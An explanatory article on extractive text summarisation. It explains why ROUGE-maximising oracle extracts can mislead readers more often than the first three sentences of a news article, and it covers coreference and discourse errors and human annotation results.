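# Why extracts chosen to match a reference summary can be less faithful than an article's first three sentences

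## What are oracle extracts, Lead-3, ROUGE and faithfulness?

Automatic summarisation shortens a text while keeping its main information. Many systems do this by copying sentences from the text, and researchers usually grade the result by counting the words it shares with a human-written summary. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) checked by hand the summaries 16 such systems produced for 100 news articles. The two systems that pick sentences for the highest possible overlap with the human-written summary produced misleading summaries most often, while taking each article's first three sentences did so least often.

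The result is odd because copying from the source should keep a summary faithful. An extractive summary, or extract, consists only of sentences, or parts of sentences, copied from the source. An abstractive summary may contain new wording, as summaries written by people usually do. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, call extraction easier because copying large chunks of text ensures a basic level of grammar and accuracy. In one of their examples, a news article reported that Muhammadu Buhari, who had just won Nigeria's presidency, was confident of thwarting criminals and others who contributed to the country's instability. A neural network that composed its own sentences summarised this as confidence that the new administration could destabilise Nigeria's economy. A sentence copied whole cannot introduce this kind of error. Xu and Lapata (2022), in *Text Summarization with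 Oracle Expectation*, credit extractive methods with avoiding hallucinations (invented content), false statements and inconsistencies.

### CNN/Daily Mail and its reference summaries

Zhang and colleagues drew their 100 articles from the test portion of CNN/Daily Mail, a collection widely used in research on summarising single news articles in English. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) originally assembled it for *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, to test whether neural networks could answer questions about a text. They gathered about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, dating from 2007 to April 2015. Both publishers add a few bullet points to each story to sum up parts of it. To make a question, Hermann and colleagues blanked out a name in a bullet point and had a model fill the gap.

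*Newsroom* (2018), a paper that introduced a larger news collection, describes how summarisation researchers join an article's bullet points into a single text and treat it as the reference summary. A reference summary, or gold summary, is the human-written summary against which researchers score a system's output. The version of the dataset that See and colleagues used has 287,226 articles for training, 13,368 for tuning and 11,490 for testing. Articles average 781 tokens (words and punctuation marks), and references average 56 tokens in three or four sentences. Each article has only one reference.

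Hermann and colleagues stress that the bullet points in these references are abstractive and do not simply copy sentences, while the analysis in *Newsroom* found a strong bias towards extraction. Both can be right if editors reuse an article's phrases while merging and trimming its sentences. Xu and Lapata reprint an article whose reference appears to have been written this way. It concerns Jasmine Coleman, a 12-year-old who went missing from home in West Sussex. The reference has three bullet points: Jasmine disappeared at around 2 AM, police believed an older man may have driven her towards London, and she has been found safe and well in Croydon. None of the article's first ten sentences contains all of this. Sentence 2 has the hour, the older man and the good outcome, but her name is in sentences 1 and 3, and Croydon is in sentences 4 and 10. Rebuilding this reference from whole sentences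 therefore requires taking them from several places in the article.

### How ROUGE scores a summary

ROUGE is a family of scores that count the words or word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. In 2004 Lin, in *ROUGE*, offered it as a substitute for human grading, which was slow: by Lin's account, a large evaluation with only a few questions on language quality and content could take more than 3,000 hours of work. The unit of counting is the n-gram, a run of *n* consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. Let $m_n$ be the number of n-grams that the summary and the reference share, where a repeated n-gram counts only as often as it occurs in both texts. Then

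$$R_n=\frac{m_n}{\text{n-grams in the reference}},\qquad P_n=\frac{m_n}{\text{n-grams in the summary}},\qquad F_1=\frac{2P_nR_n}{P_n+R_n}.$$

Recall, $R_n$, is the share of the reference that appears in the summary, and Lin's original ROUGE-N measured only recall. A system can raise its recall by writing more, so later work added precision, $P_n$, the share of the summary that appears in the reference. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) explains that precision penalizes very long output. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. *Overview of FinMMEval 2026 Task 2* (2026) describes a competition on answering financial questions that still ranks entrants by average ROUGE-1 F1.

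In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman" and a system writes "police kill the gunman". Three of the four words match, so ROUGE-1 precision, recall and F1 are all 3/4. Of the three word pairs in each text, only "the gunman" matches, so ROUGE-2 is 1/3. The sentence "the gunman kill police" gets the same scores, although it reverses who killed whom. Lin also proposed ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that both texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. It gives the two sentences 0.75 and 0.5. Extra words also affect the score, because they lower precision. "Police killed the gunman on Friday evening" has a ROUGE-1 recall of 4/4 but a precision of 4/7, so its F1 is about 0.73, slightly below the 0.75 for "police kill the gunman".

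These formulas do not use the source article. ROUGE compares two summaries, so its value would be the same even if the article contradicted both. The human judgements that Lin used to validate the scores had a similar limit, because judges compared each system's summary with one human summary and estimated how much of the human summary's content it covered. Agreement with these judges is evidence that ROUGE tracks content, but not that it tracks whether a summary misrepresents its source. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe ROUGE as a measure of content selection that is not designed to address faithfulness.

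### Oracle extracts and how to find them

An oracle extract is the extract with the highest ROUGE score against the reference. Hirao, Nishino and colleagues (2017), in *Enumeration of Extractive Oracle Summaries*, write this as

$$O=\underset{S\subseteq D}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{ROUGE}_n(R,S)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(S)\le L_{\max},$$

where $D$ is the set of all sentences in the source, $R$ the reference or references, $\ell(S)$ the number of words in the extract $S$, and $L_{\max}$ the length limit. Their ROUGE is recall, so the limit is essential: without it the whole article would win. Researchers who maximise F1 can do without a strict limit, because every unmatched word lowers precision.

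The algorithm is called an "oracle" because it chooses sentences using the reference summary, which no real summariser has. Nobody can therefore run it on an article that has no human summary yet.

The usual way to find an oracle is a greedy search, which Nallapati and colleagues described in *SummaRuNNer* (2016), a paper on a neural network that selects sentences. The search starts with an empty extract. At each step, it tries adding each remaining sentence, computes the ROUGE score of the enlarged extract against the whole reference, and keeps the sentence that gives the highest score. It never removes a sentence it has added, and it stops when no remaining sentence raises the score.

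A made-up article has three sentences: (A) "The girl vanished from home on Friday night." (B) "Police found her safe." (C) "She was in Croydon." Its seven-word reference summary is "Police found the girl safe in Croydon". With ROUGE-1 F1 as the score, the search goes as follows.

| Round | Extract tried | Words | Words shared with the reference | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 8 | 2 | 0.27 |
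| 1 | **B** | 4 | 3 | **0.55** |
| 1 | C | 4 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 2 | A + B | 12 | 5 | 0.53 |
| 2 | **B + C** | 8 | 5 | **0.67** |
| 3 | A + B + C | 16 | 7 | 0.61 |

The search selects sentence B in the first round and C in the second. In the third round, sentence A would add the two missing words, "the" and "girl", but also six unmatched words. This would lower F1, so the search stops. The oracle extract is "Police found her safe. She was in Croydon", and a reader can't tell from it who "she" is.

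A greedy search can miss the best combination of sentences, and checking every combination soon becomes impractical. In *The Potential and Limitations of Automatic Sentence Extraction for Summarization*, Lin and Hovy counted 75,287,520 different 100-word extracts for an article of 100 sentences of 20 words each. The average CNN/Daily Mail news article has only 39 sentences, according to See and colleagues, so it has 9,139 possible three-sentence extracts, few enough for a computer to try them all.

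Schluter (2017), in *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE*, proved that finding the exact oracle is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly for every document. The proof turns a problem about networks into a summarisation task. It starts with a network in which every node has three neighbours, and treats each node as a word. Each node also gets a four-word "sentence" that lists the node and its neighbours, and the reference lists every node once. An extract of *k* sentences then has the highest ROUGE-1 recall exactly when its *k* nodes and their neighbours include as many of the network's nodes as possible. Choosing such nodes is known to be NP-hard, and an algorithm that always found the oracle quickly would also solve that problem quickly. Schluter extends the proof to longer n-grams by padding the sentences with a dummy word.

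Hirao and colleagues still found a practical way to get exact answers, by restating the search as an integer linear program, a standard type of problem with whole-number unknowns for which good general-purpose software exists. Each sentence has an unknown that is 1 if the extract includes it and 0 if not, and each n-gram of the reference has one that counts its matches. The software maximises the total number of matches while keeping the extract within the length limit. No n-gram may have more matches than it has occurrences in the chosen sentences or in the reference.

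Greedy search scores about as well as exact search. Schluter built greedy and exact oracles for three collections. On newswire from 2004, the greedy oracle reached a ROUGE-1 of 50.5 per cent and the exact one 49.9; on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, they reached 83.6 and 84.2. (Greedy can score higher because the scoring software cut off its last sentence at the length limit, whereas the exact method had to fit whole sentences.) The choice of sentences is less stable than the score, because quite different extracts can come close to the top score. Xu and Lapata tried beam search, which keeps many partial extracts at once where greedy search keeps one, and estimated that it could improve around 8 to 20 per cent of greedy labels. Among the first ten sentences of the Jasmine Coleman article, greedy search picks 2, 4 and 5, and beam search picks 1 and 5.

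The result also depends on which ROUGE score the researcher maximises. Kedzie, McKeown and Daumé (2018), in *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization*, used ROUGE-1. *Neural Document Summarization by Jointly Learning to Score and Select Sentences* (2018) used ROUGE-2 F1, and its search tried all single sentences, then all pairs, and so on until a larger size brought no improvement. Oracles also differ in the unit they select. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues includes one oracle that selects whole sentences and a discourse-unit oracle that selects clause-sized pieces, so it can leave out the part of a sentence that does not match the reference.

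### What oracles are for

Researchers first wanted oracle extracts as an upper limit on how well extractive systems could score. At the Document Understanding Conference, a large evaluation sponsored by the US government, most systems had done no better than a baseline that copied the opening of each article. Many researchers concluded that extraction from news could not be improved further. Lin and Hovy disputed this in 2003. They searched exhaustively through articles of fewer than 30 sentences for the 100-word extract with the best single-word recall. These oracle extracts averaged 0.650, compared with 0.465 for a leading automatic system and 0.456 for the opening of the article, so better extracts clearly existed by this measure.

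Lin and Hovy also compared human summaries with each other. Even the two that agreed best for each article had an average overlap of only 0.546, so the oracle resembled a given person's summary more closely than another person's summary did. They warned that an "oracle approximating one human would fail miserably with another". Schluter found the same pattern on the 2004 newswire collection, where one human summary scored 39.9 per cent on ROUGE-1 against the others, about ten points below the oracles. A score above the human level suggests that the oracle has been fitted to one person's wording, and is weak evidence that the extract is a better summary.

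Oracles are also used in training, where they affect systems that people might run. To train a network to select sentences, researchers need examples with each sentence labelled "include" or "leave out". Datasets such as CNN/Daily Mail have only articles and human-written summaries, without these labels. Researchers usually compute a greedy oracle for every training article and label the sentences it selects "include". Xu and Lapata call greedy search the most popular method by far.

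Building oracle extracts greedily is still standard. In *LexLattice*, Rittikar and Ramanna (2026) present a system that summarises European Union legislation in all 24 official languages by selecting paragraphs. They build a greedy oracle for each legal act, citing standard practice. At each step they add the paragraph that most increases the average of ROUGE-1 F1 and ROUGE-2 F1, and they stop when no paragraph increases it or when they have 40. The network then learns to rank paragraphs in the order they were added. *Text Summarization With Graph Attention Networks* (2026) uses a similar greedy selection on discourse units. Rittikar and Ramanna chose extraction for the sake of faithfulness, because a reader can trace verbatim provisions back to the act. But they choose the oracle's paragraphs by overlap with a reference summary, without checking what those paragraphs convey when read together.

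### Lead-3

Lead-3 is a baseline that uses the first three sentences of an article as the summary. It needs no reference summary, training or estimate of which sentences are important. Researchers include it as a minimum that a serious system should beat.

Lead-3 has proved surprisingly hard to beat on news. See and colleagues reported that it scored 40.34 for ROUGE-1 F1 and 17.70 for ROUGE-2 F1 on CNN/Daily Mail. Their best abstractive model, which clearly improved on earlier ones, reached 39.53 and 17.28. Trained extractive systems do a little better. Kedzie and colleagues, who allowed every summary about 100 words and measured ROUGE-2 recall, got 24.4 for the opening of the article, 25.6 for their best trained system and 36.2 for the greedy oracle. The trained system's gain over the opening was about a tenth of the oracle's. Lead-3 is still a strong baseline. In *Can Classical Semantic-Extractive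 Summarization Be Evaluated in Hindi?* (2026), a system that selects sentences without training data reached a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.186 on 200 Hindi documents, against 0.228 for Lead-3. TextRank, a long-established method, also scored below Lead-3.

In these comparisons, Lead-3 gets a respectable ROUGE score and oracle extracts score far higher. But ROUGE measures overlap with the reference summary, not whether an extract gives readers a correct idea of the article.

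### Faithfulness, and three things it is easily confused with

Faithfulness is whether a summary gives its reader a true picture of what the source says. When people call a summary "good" or "accurate", they tend to mix faithfulness with other properties, which differ in what the summary is compared with.

| Property | Question | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | How many words or word pairs does the summary share with the reference? | One human-written summary |
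| Coverage | Does the summary include the important content? | The main points of the source |
| Faithfulness | Does the summary give a true picture of what the source says? | The source as a whole |
| Truth | Are the summary's statements correct? | The world |

Overlap is an imperfect proxy for coverage because a summary gets no credit for using a synonym or for including an important point that the reference omits. When Lin and Hovy compared pairs of human summaries of the same article, the average single-word overlap was only 0.40. They attributed such gaps partly to paraphrase and partly to disagreement about what matters.

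Coverage and faithfulness can diverge, as they do in the Jasmine Coleman article. Lead-3 would give the girl's name, the hour, the fear about an older man and the news that she is safe some 50 miles from home. Its coverage would be incomplete because it would leave out Croydon, which the reference includes, but nothing in the three sentences would mislead a reader about the story. An extract consisting only of sentence 5, in which police fear that an older man may have driven her to London and appeal for information, would match much of the second bullet point. But a reader would naturally conclude that the child is still missing, when the article opens with the news that she has been found.

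A faithful summary can still be false, because the source itself may be wrong. If the police had given reporters the wrong hour, a faithful summary would repeat it. A summariser who corrected the hour without saying so would make the summary more accurate but less faithful.

Sentence 5 also illustrates two senses of "faithful". Much research on abstractive summaries uses a narrow sense, in which a summary is faithful if the source entails it, meaning that the summary must be true whenever the source is. The one-sentence extract passes that test, since the article does state that police had this fear. Zhang and colleagues use a broader sense, which also counts a summary as unfaithful if every statement in it follows from the source but the selection leaves the reader with an ambiguous or wrong impression. They regard failures of entailment as more severe. The broader sense is important for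 extracts because copying a whole sentence does not introduce a wrong name or verb, so any problem must come from the text now next to it or the context left out.

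## How can sentences copied word for word mislead a reader?

A journalist writes each sentence of an article for people who have just read the one before it. "She" is clear because the previous sentence named a woman, and "but" makes sense because the previous sentence set up a contrast. An extractive system may copy a sentence and leave out the one it depends on. Readers then connect "she" or "but" to whatever sentence now comes before it, and can believe something the journalist never wrote, even though each copied sentence was accurate in the article.

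Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for errors between sentences. They concede that some people may prefer to read extracted sentences independently, but they think it reasonable to read an extract as one text, with its sentences in their original order.

Sentences depend on each other in two main ways. Some contain anaphors, expressions such as "he" or "the ship" that get their meaning from another mention (the antecedent). Two expressions corefer when they refer to the same thing. Zhang and colleagues count pronouns as anaphors, and phrases such as "the ship" or "these men" unless readers can understand the phrase without an antecedent or the article doesn't contain one either. Sentences can also contain discourse linking terms, words or phrases such as "because", "but", "also" or "as a result" that tie them to the surrounding text. If a system extracts clause-sized pieces, a piece can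 also depend on the rest of its own sentence.

Four of the five error types concern these dependencies, and the fifth covers any other way of misleading.

| Error type | What goes wrong in the extract | Does the source entail the extract? |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | An anaphor refers to something different from what it refers to in the source | No |
| Incomplete coreference | An anaphor has no antecedent, or it is unclear which antecedent it has | Yes, but the meaning is ambiguous |
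| Incorrect discourse | A linking term or a piece of a sentence connects to the wrong text, which implies a fact or relation that is not in the source | No |
| Incomplete discourse | A linking term or a piece of a sentence appears without the text needed to complete it | Yes, but the meaning is ambiguous |
| Other misleading information | The selection creates a wrong impression in some other way, for example about the outcome or the mood of the story | Yes, but the impression is biased |

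### References that change or lose their meaning

One article in the study is a CNN story about trash on Mount Everest. It opens with the fact that most climbers who attempt the mountain do not reach the top. The next two sentences add that the climbers do leave their trash, and that there are thousands of pounds of it. The sentence after those begins "That's why" and reports that an Indian army team plans to climb the mountain and bring down at least 4,000 kilograms of waste. In the article, "that" refers to the trash.

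A trained extractive system copied the sentence about unsuccessful climbers and the sentence about the Indian team, but skipped the two sentences between them. In its extract, "that" refers to the climbers' failure, so a reader would believe that the army is going to collect waste because most people do not reach the summit. This error is called incorrect coreference, and it occurs here even though both copied sentences are accurate.

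Incorrect coreference can also change the outcome of a story. In another of the articles, North Korea demanded that Mexico release a cargo ship, the Mu Du Bong, and its crew. Mexican authorities said the crew would soon go home, and the article uses "they" for the crew alone. In the extract, "they" follows a demand for the release of "the vessel and crew" and a sentence about the ship running aground. A reader would conclude that Mexico was returning the ship too, and so had met North Korea's demand in full.

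In the example of incomplete coreference, an article reports that the California Public Utilities Commission ordered Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) to pay a record $1.6 billion penalty for running its gas pipelines unsafely. Near the end, the article gives the company's customer numbers "according to its website". The sentence before is about PG&E, so "its" means PG&E's. The extract contains only the opening sentence and the one with the customer numbers, so "its" could refer to either PG&E or the commission.

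This ambiguity does little harm, because the customers are PG&E's on either reading and the reader is unsure only about who published the figures. An unclear pronoun matters more when the main claim depends on it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-sentence source, "Jack eats an orange. John eats an apple", and the summary "He eats an apple". The summary is true if "he" is John and false if "he" is Jack, and a reader who has only the summary can't tell which is meant.

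An anaphor that has lost its antecedent is incorrect if something else in the extract fits it, and incomplete if nothing does. Two extracts from the Everest article contain these two errors in the same words, "That's why". In the first, an unrelated sentence comes before "That's why" and supplies a false reason for the expedition. The second, by the discourse-unit oracle, begins with "That's why", so "that" has no antecedent and the reader never learns the reason.

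### Connections that break or join the wrong things

The discourse-unit oracle's extract from the Everest article also contains the example of incorrect discourse. According to CNN, more than 200 climbers have died attempting to climb the peak, but the oracle selected only "More than 200 climbers have died". From the next sentence, which explains that the Indian expedition is not the first attempt at a clean-up, it selected only the end, beginning with "to clean up the trash". Together, the two pieces seem to form one sentence, and a reader would believe that more than 200 climbers have died cleaning up trash on Everest.

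Readers may also infer a connection between two complete sentences just because one follows the other. Zhang and colleagues did not count these unstated connections as discourse errors, because they were rare in the data and would have been hard to label consistently. They counted only errors that involve a linking term or a piece of a sentence.

Incomplete discourse is sometimes easy to see. A third extract from the Everest article opens with "But they do leave their trash", and any reader will notice that the first half of the contrast is missing and "they" is unexplained. The problem is harder to see in a story about quintuplets. In April, Danielle Busby gave birth in Houston to five girls, the world's first set of female quintuplets since 1969. Early news reports called them the first all-female quintuplets born in the United States. A reader then alerted CNN to old newspaper clippings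 about a set born in San Antonio in 1959, and the article corrects the earlier reports.

The discourse-unit oracle's extract ends with "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets". Zhang and colleagues point out that the words "born in the U.S." are missing, so readers may think the girls were the first anywhere. They label this incomplete discourse, a type of error in which they consider the extract to be entailed by the source. That is hard to accept here, because the oracle also cut "Early news reports said" from the start of the sentence and left out the correction that follows. The extract therefore states as fact a claim that CNN attributed to others and then showed to be wrong. The claim also conflicts with the extract's first line, which implies that an earlier set was born in 1969. By the strict standard of entailment, the extract is unfaithful, so the label understates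 the error's seriousness.

The example also shows a risk specific to extracting parts of sentences. An extracted clause can lose words like "reports said" or "police fear", which a whole sentence would normally keep, and so present someone's claim as fact even though every remaining word comes from the source.

### Accurate sentences that give a wrong impression

Some extracts mislead mainly through what they leave out. CNN's report on a steak-eating contest in Amarillo, Texas, first describes teams of "hulking football players and pro wrestlers" competing against a 124-pound mother of four, in a contest that "wasn't even close". The reader learns only afterward that the mother, Molly Schuyler, won easily by eating three 72-ounce steaks. An extract that left out her win could suggest that she lost.

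A trained extractive system selected three sentences, one each about the players and wrestlers, the lopsided result and the 13 pounds of steak. It left out Schuyler. A reader would believe that the players and wrestlers won and ate the 13 pounds. The journalist wanted readers to expect this for a moment, but the extract stops before the surprise.

Two annotators labelled this extract as misleading. Zhang and colleagues kept the category open so that annotators could mark any summary that seemed biased or left them with a wrong impression. They cite research by Gentzkow and others on how filtering and selection produce media bias. Every summary leaves out most of its source, so an omission is an error only when it changes what readers conclude from what remains. The one-sentence extract about Jasmine Coleman would qualify, because it omits the news that she is safe.

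This type overlaps with the others. In the steak extract, "On one side" has no matching "on another", and "That's more than 13 pounds" appears without the list of food that "that" refers to, so an annotator could reasonably have marked a discourse error or a coreference error too. To stop annotators from counting one fault twice, Zhang and colleagues ranked the types by priority, with incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse first, then the two incomplete types, then misleading information. Each fault gets only one label, but an extract with several faults can have several.

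### Is an unclear reference a fault of faithfulness?

By the narrow definition of faithfulness, only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse make an extract unfaithful. Both make the extract imply something the source does not support, such as that failed climbs are the reason for a clean-up, or that clean-ups have killed 200 people. According to Zhang and colleagues, the source entails extracts with the other three types of error.

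One could object that an extract with a stray "its" or "but" has a coherence problem but makes no false statement, so calling it unfaithful makes extraction look worse than it is. A reader who notices that something is missing can also go back to the article, whereas nothing warns a reader that a fact is invented.

Earlier research mostly treated broken references as only a matter of style. Smith, Danielsson and Jönsson (2012), in *A More Cohesive Summarizer*, counted them to measure cohesion, meaning how well a text holds together, and assessed content separately. Friedrich, Valeeva and Palmer (2014), in *LQVSumm*, classed pronouns without antecedents as violations of "linguistic quality". They marked such violations in 1,935 extractive summaries by 44 systems and compared the counts with human readability scores. Systems with more violations per summary tended to have lower readability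 scores, with a correlation of −0.82. But readability scores don't measure whether a summary misled the grader, so the correlation doesn't show that these faults are only a matter of style.

Zhang and colleagues accept that incomplete references pass the formal test of entailment, but they argue that readers have to interpret an ambiguous text somehow and may choose an interpretation that the source contradicts. "He eats an apple" is faithful only for readers who take "he" to mean John. They also write that it would be equally valid to treat incomplete coreference, incomplete discourse and misleading information separately, because these are less severe than the two errors that break entailment. They grouped all five under "broad unfaithfulness" for completeness.

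A sentence copied word for word can mislead a reader when the extract offers a plausible but wrong antecedent for a pronoun. Steinberger, Poesio and colleagues (2007), in *Two uses of anaphora resolution in summarization*, give an example from a story about Sam Walton, the founder of Wal-Mart, visiting one of his stores in Florida. In their extract, Sively, the store manager, says he had suspected the boss might turn up. The next sentence begins "He also joined the singer on stage". In the article, that sentence follows one about Walton, so "he" is Walton. Steinberger and colleagues say the pronoun in the extract could refer to either man, and their software took it to mean Sively. A reader who does the same will believe that the store manager sang a duet and led the customers in the company cheer. That belief is false whether an annotator calls the reference "incomplete" or "incorrect".

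The reply is weaker for an extract that opens with "But they do leave their trash". This will puzzle readers but is unlikely to mislead them about Everest. The PG&E example is similar, because both readings of "its" lead to nearly the same conclusion. The harm an incomplete reference does therefore depends more on the particular text than on the error type.

The number of extracts counted as unfaithful depends heavily on the definition, because the incomplete types were much more common than the incorrect ones. A count of all five types measures how often extracts could confuse or mislead someone. Counting only the two incorrect types comes closer to measuring how often extracts imply something the source does not support, though it leaves out cases like the quintuplets.

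### Earlier warnings and earlier error types

Steinberger and colleagues warned of these problems in 2007, long before anyone compared oracles with Lead-3. They wrote that extraction can "wreak havoc" with the interpretation of anaphors, because an anaphor may have no interpretation in the extract or a different one from the original. Zhang and colleagues later called these risks incomplete and incorrect coreference. In one of their examples, an article names Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher in its first sentence and calls her "she" in the second. Readers of an extract with only the second sentence could not tell who is speaking.

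Zhang and colleagues cite similar warnings. In 2010, Gupta and Lehal described "dangling" anaphora and noted that readers may misinterpret pronouns when extracts are stitched together. Barzilay and colleagues observed in 1999 that extracting similar sentences from several documents could bias the summary towards some of the sources. In 2008, Cheung found that extracts from opinionated texts failed to convey how controversial the subject was.

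According to Zhang and colleagues, none of these works proposed a typology of errors or measured how unfaithful extracts are. This may be true of the works they list, but it gives too strong an impression of a gap. Kaspersson, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *This also affects the context*, had already sorted the errors in extracts into types and counted them. They summarised 30 texts to five different degrees and had human judges tag the errors. They used three main types:

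- Erroneous anaphoric reference: an anaphor refers to the wrong antecedent, often because the right one is missing and another one fits.
- Broken anaphoric reference: the extract does not include the antecedent.
- Absent cohesion or context: the extracted sentences do not hold together, or lack the background a reader needs.

Both kinds of reference error can be divided further by whether the expression that refers back is a noun phrase, a proper name or a pronoun. *Keeping an Eye on the Context* (Rennes, 2013) gives an example of a broken reference from an article about the economist Gary Becker. One sentence explains that higher pay makes people want to work more and stay at home less. The next begins "This has the effect that" and describes households buying more ready-made meals. The extract includes only the second sentence, so "this" no longer refers to anything.

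Absent context and broken references were the most common errors in the study by Kaspersson and colleagues. As summaries kept less of the text, some types of error rose or fell steadily, while others followed a U-shaped curve or levelled off. Rennes reports that errors were most frequent in summaries that kept a third of the text, at 20.6 per 100 sentences. A three-sentence CNN/Daily Mail extract is much shorter, at about a thirteenth of an average article. Shorter extracts omit more antecedents, and Smith and colleagues note that broken references are especially common in short summaries. But because the types of error followed different patterns, the rate in longer summaries is not a reliable estimate for shorter ones.

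Two years later, Friedrich and colleagues added a more detailed scheme for classifying faults in 100-word summaries of sets of ten news articles. It covers 13 faults, including redundant information, ungrammatical sentences and stray datelines. Several are close but not exact matches for the later error types, as the table shows.

| Zhang and colleagues | Kaspersson and colleagues | Friedrich and colleagues |
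|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | Erroneous anaphoric reference | Pronoun with misleading antecedent |
| Incomplete coreference | Broken anaphoric reference | Pronoun without antecedent; definite noun phrase without reference |
| Incorrect discourse | No separate type | Inappropriate discourse connective |
| Incomplete discourse | Absent cohesion or context | Inappropriate discourse connective; incomplete sentence |
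| Other misleading information | No equivalent | No equivalent |

Friedrich and colleagues give an example of an inappropriate connective. One sentence says that a lawyer could not be reached for comment, and the next starts with "And" and says that the person who cooperates first gets the biggest reward. The "And" wrongly suggests that the two sentences are related.

Researchers had already distinguished missing antecedents from wrong ones and counted both errors. Zhang and colleagues added misleading selection. They also treated all of these errors as problems of faithfulness, whereas earlier work had treated them as problems of cohesion or readability. This allowed them to ask whether the extracts with the best overlap scores also represent the article accurately.

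### Do readers notice the errors?

A reader who connects a pronoun to the wrong person has no reason to check the article, unlike one who notices that the pronoun makes no sense. In *The Impact of Cohesion Errors in Extraction Based Summaries*, Rennes and Jönsson tracked readers' eyes to study what they notice. The 23 participants, all students and native speakers of Swedish, each read four articles from a popular-science magazine, which a program had cut to a third of their length by extracting sentences. The students did not know they were reading summaries.

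The four texts had 34 errors in 51 sentences, a far higher rate than the average of 20.6 per 100 sentences. Judges in the study by Kaspersson and colleagues had already tagged these errors. Rennes and Jönsson counted fixations, the short pauses in which the eye rests on one spot, usually for 200 to 300 milliseconds. They corrected the counts for the size of each area, because larger areas attract more fixations.

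| Part of the text | Number of errors | Average fixations, corrected for size |
|---|---|---|
| Absent cohesion or context | 16 | 8.69 |
| Pronoun without its antecedent | 10 | 6.14 |
| Pronoun with a wrong antecedent | 4 | 2.28 |
| Noun phrase without its antecedent | 4 | 1.75 |
| Rest of the text | – | 1.25 |

The students fixated significantly more often on all four kinds of error than on the rest of the text, and most often on missing context. But these fixations were no longer and the students' pupils were no wider, so these measures gave no sign of greater mental effort. Rennes and Jönsson suggest that many short fixations may mean readers were looking for information they expected to find.

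Readers fixated far less often on pronouns with a wrong antecedent than on pronouns with no antecedent. Rennes and Jönsson think this is because the extract contains something the pronoun could refer to, so readers don't need to search. They conclude that readers did not always notice these errors, and warn that they may misunderstand the text as a result. If this is right, a wrong antecedent, which is one of the two errors that break entailment, is also among the hardest errors to notice.

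The evidence for this is weak, because the texts contained only four such pronouns. Rennes, whose thesis describes the same experiment, adds that all four occurred alongside missing context. The few extra fixations may therefore have been a reaction to the missing context, in which case readers might not have noticed the wrong pronouns at all. But when the students later highlighted the passages they had found difficult, some marked wrong pronouns. They rated these about as difficult as the other errors, at 1.82 on a scale from 1 to 3.

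Even people who look for reference errors, which are faults in how a summary refers to people and things, disagree about them. Friedrich and colleagues had two annotators mark the same 100 summaries. The second annotator marked only 54.5 per cent of the reference errors that the first had marked, compared with 83.3 per cent of the faults in whole clauses or sentences. The second annotator may have overlooked some unclear references or understood them without difficulty.

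Rennes and Jönsson also conclude that cohesion errors make a text more tiring to read but do not affect comprehension. They base this partly on two texts of equal length, one with twelve errors and one with nine. Students found the text with twelve errors more exhausting, but did not rate it as significantly harder to understand. However, the students only rated how easy each text was, and were not tested on what they had understood. A student who confidently took "he" to be the wrong man would also call the text easy.

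## How many errors did human readers find in oracle extracts and in Lead-3?

Zhang and colleagues had annotators compare every extract with its article. For the same 100 articles, the annotators marked 5 errors in the Lead-3 extracts, 63 in those from the oracle that selects whole sentences, and 104 in those from the oracle that selects discourse units.

### How the annotators worked

Zhang and colleagues chose the 100 articles at random and collected a summary of each from 16 extractive systems, for a total of 1,600 summaries. The systems were the two oracles, Lead-3, eight systems trained on articles with reference summaries, and five that need no such training. Zhang and colleagues programmed the sentence oracle and Lead-3 themselves. For the rest, they mostly used outputs or code that other researchers had released. They kept the extracted sentences in the order of the article, so none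 of the errors comes from reordering. An early version of the study covered 15 systems, and the version published at a computational linguistics conference in July 2023 added HiStruct+.

Four people did the annotation, which took about three months for the first 15 systems. Two were doctoral students trained in language processing who co-wrote the paper. The other two were computer science undergraduates who did research in the same field. Zhang and colleagues chose not to hire online crowd workers because they thought the task required some background in linguistics.

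The annotators saw the summary first, followed by the whole article with the extracted sentences underlined. In both texts, a program gave the same colour to expressions it classified as referring to the same thing. Such programs make mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues told the annotators to use the colours with caution. For each of the five error types, the annotator answered yes or no and had to justify any yes. To report an incorrect coreference, for example, they had to identify the word, such as "he" in the second sentence, and explain why it was wrong.

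Two annotators labelled each summary independently. They then discussed their differences on the four coreference and discourse errors until they agreed, because Zhang and colleagues considered these errors largely objective. They did not have to agree on "other misleading information". Each annotator looked again at any summary that only their partner had called misleading, and the summary counted as misleading only if both then said yes. Among the first 15 systems, at least one annotator called 140 summaries misleading, but both did so for only 74.

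### What they found

Of the 1,600 summaries, 30.3 per cent had at least one error.

| Error type | Share of the 1,600 summaries |
|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse | 1.1% |
| Incomplete discourse | 10.7% |
| Other misleading information | 4.9% |

The shares add up to more than 30.3 per cent because some summaries had several types of error.

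Zhang and colleagues compare their figure of 30 per cent for extracts with two earlier studies of abstractive summaries on the same dataset. Cao and others found in 2018 that about 30 per cent of the summaries were not entailed by their articles, and in the 2021 study that introduced the FRANK benchmark, about 42 per cent were judged unfaithful. The two figures of 30 per cent are not comparable, because Cao's covers only failures of entailment, and the two error types that break entailment affected at most about 5 per cent of the extracts.

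The error rate also varied greatly between systems. The next table gives each system's ROUGE-2 F1 on the 100 articles and its error score, which is the average number of error types marked per summary, from 0 to 5.

| System | Kind | ROUGE-2 F1 | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead-3** | No training | 13.03 | **0.05** |
| PacSum with BERT | No training | 13.98 | 0.13 |
| MatchSumm | Trained | 15.42 | 0.22 |
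| HeterGraph | Trained | 14.05 | 0.24 |
| BERT+LSTM+PN+RL | Trained | 14.34 | 0.25 |
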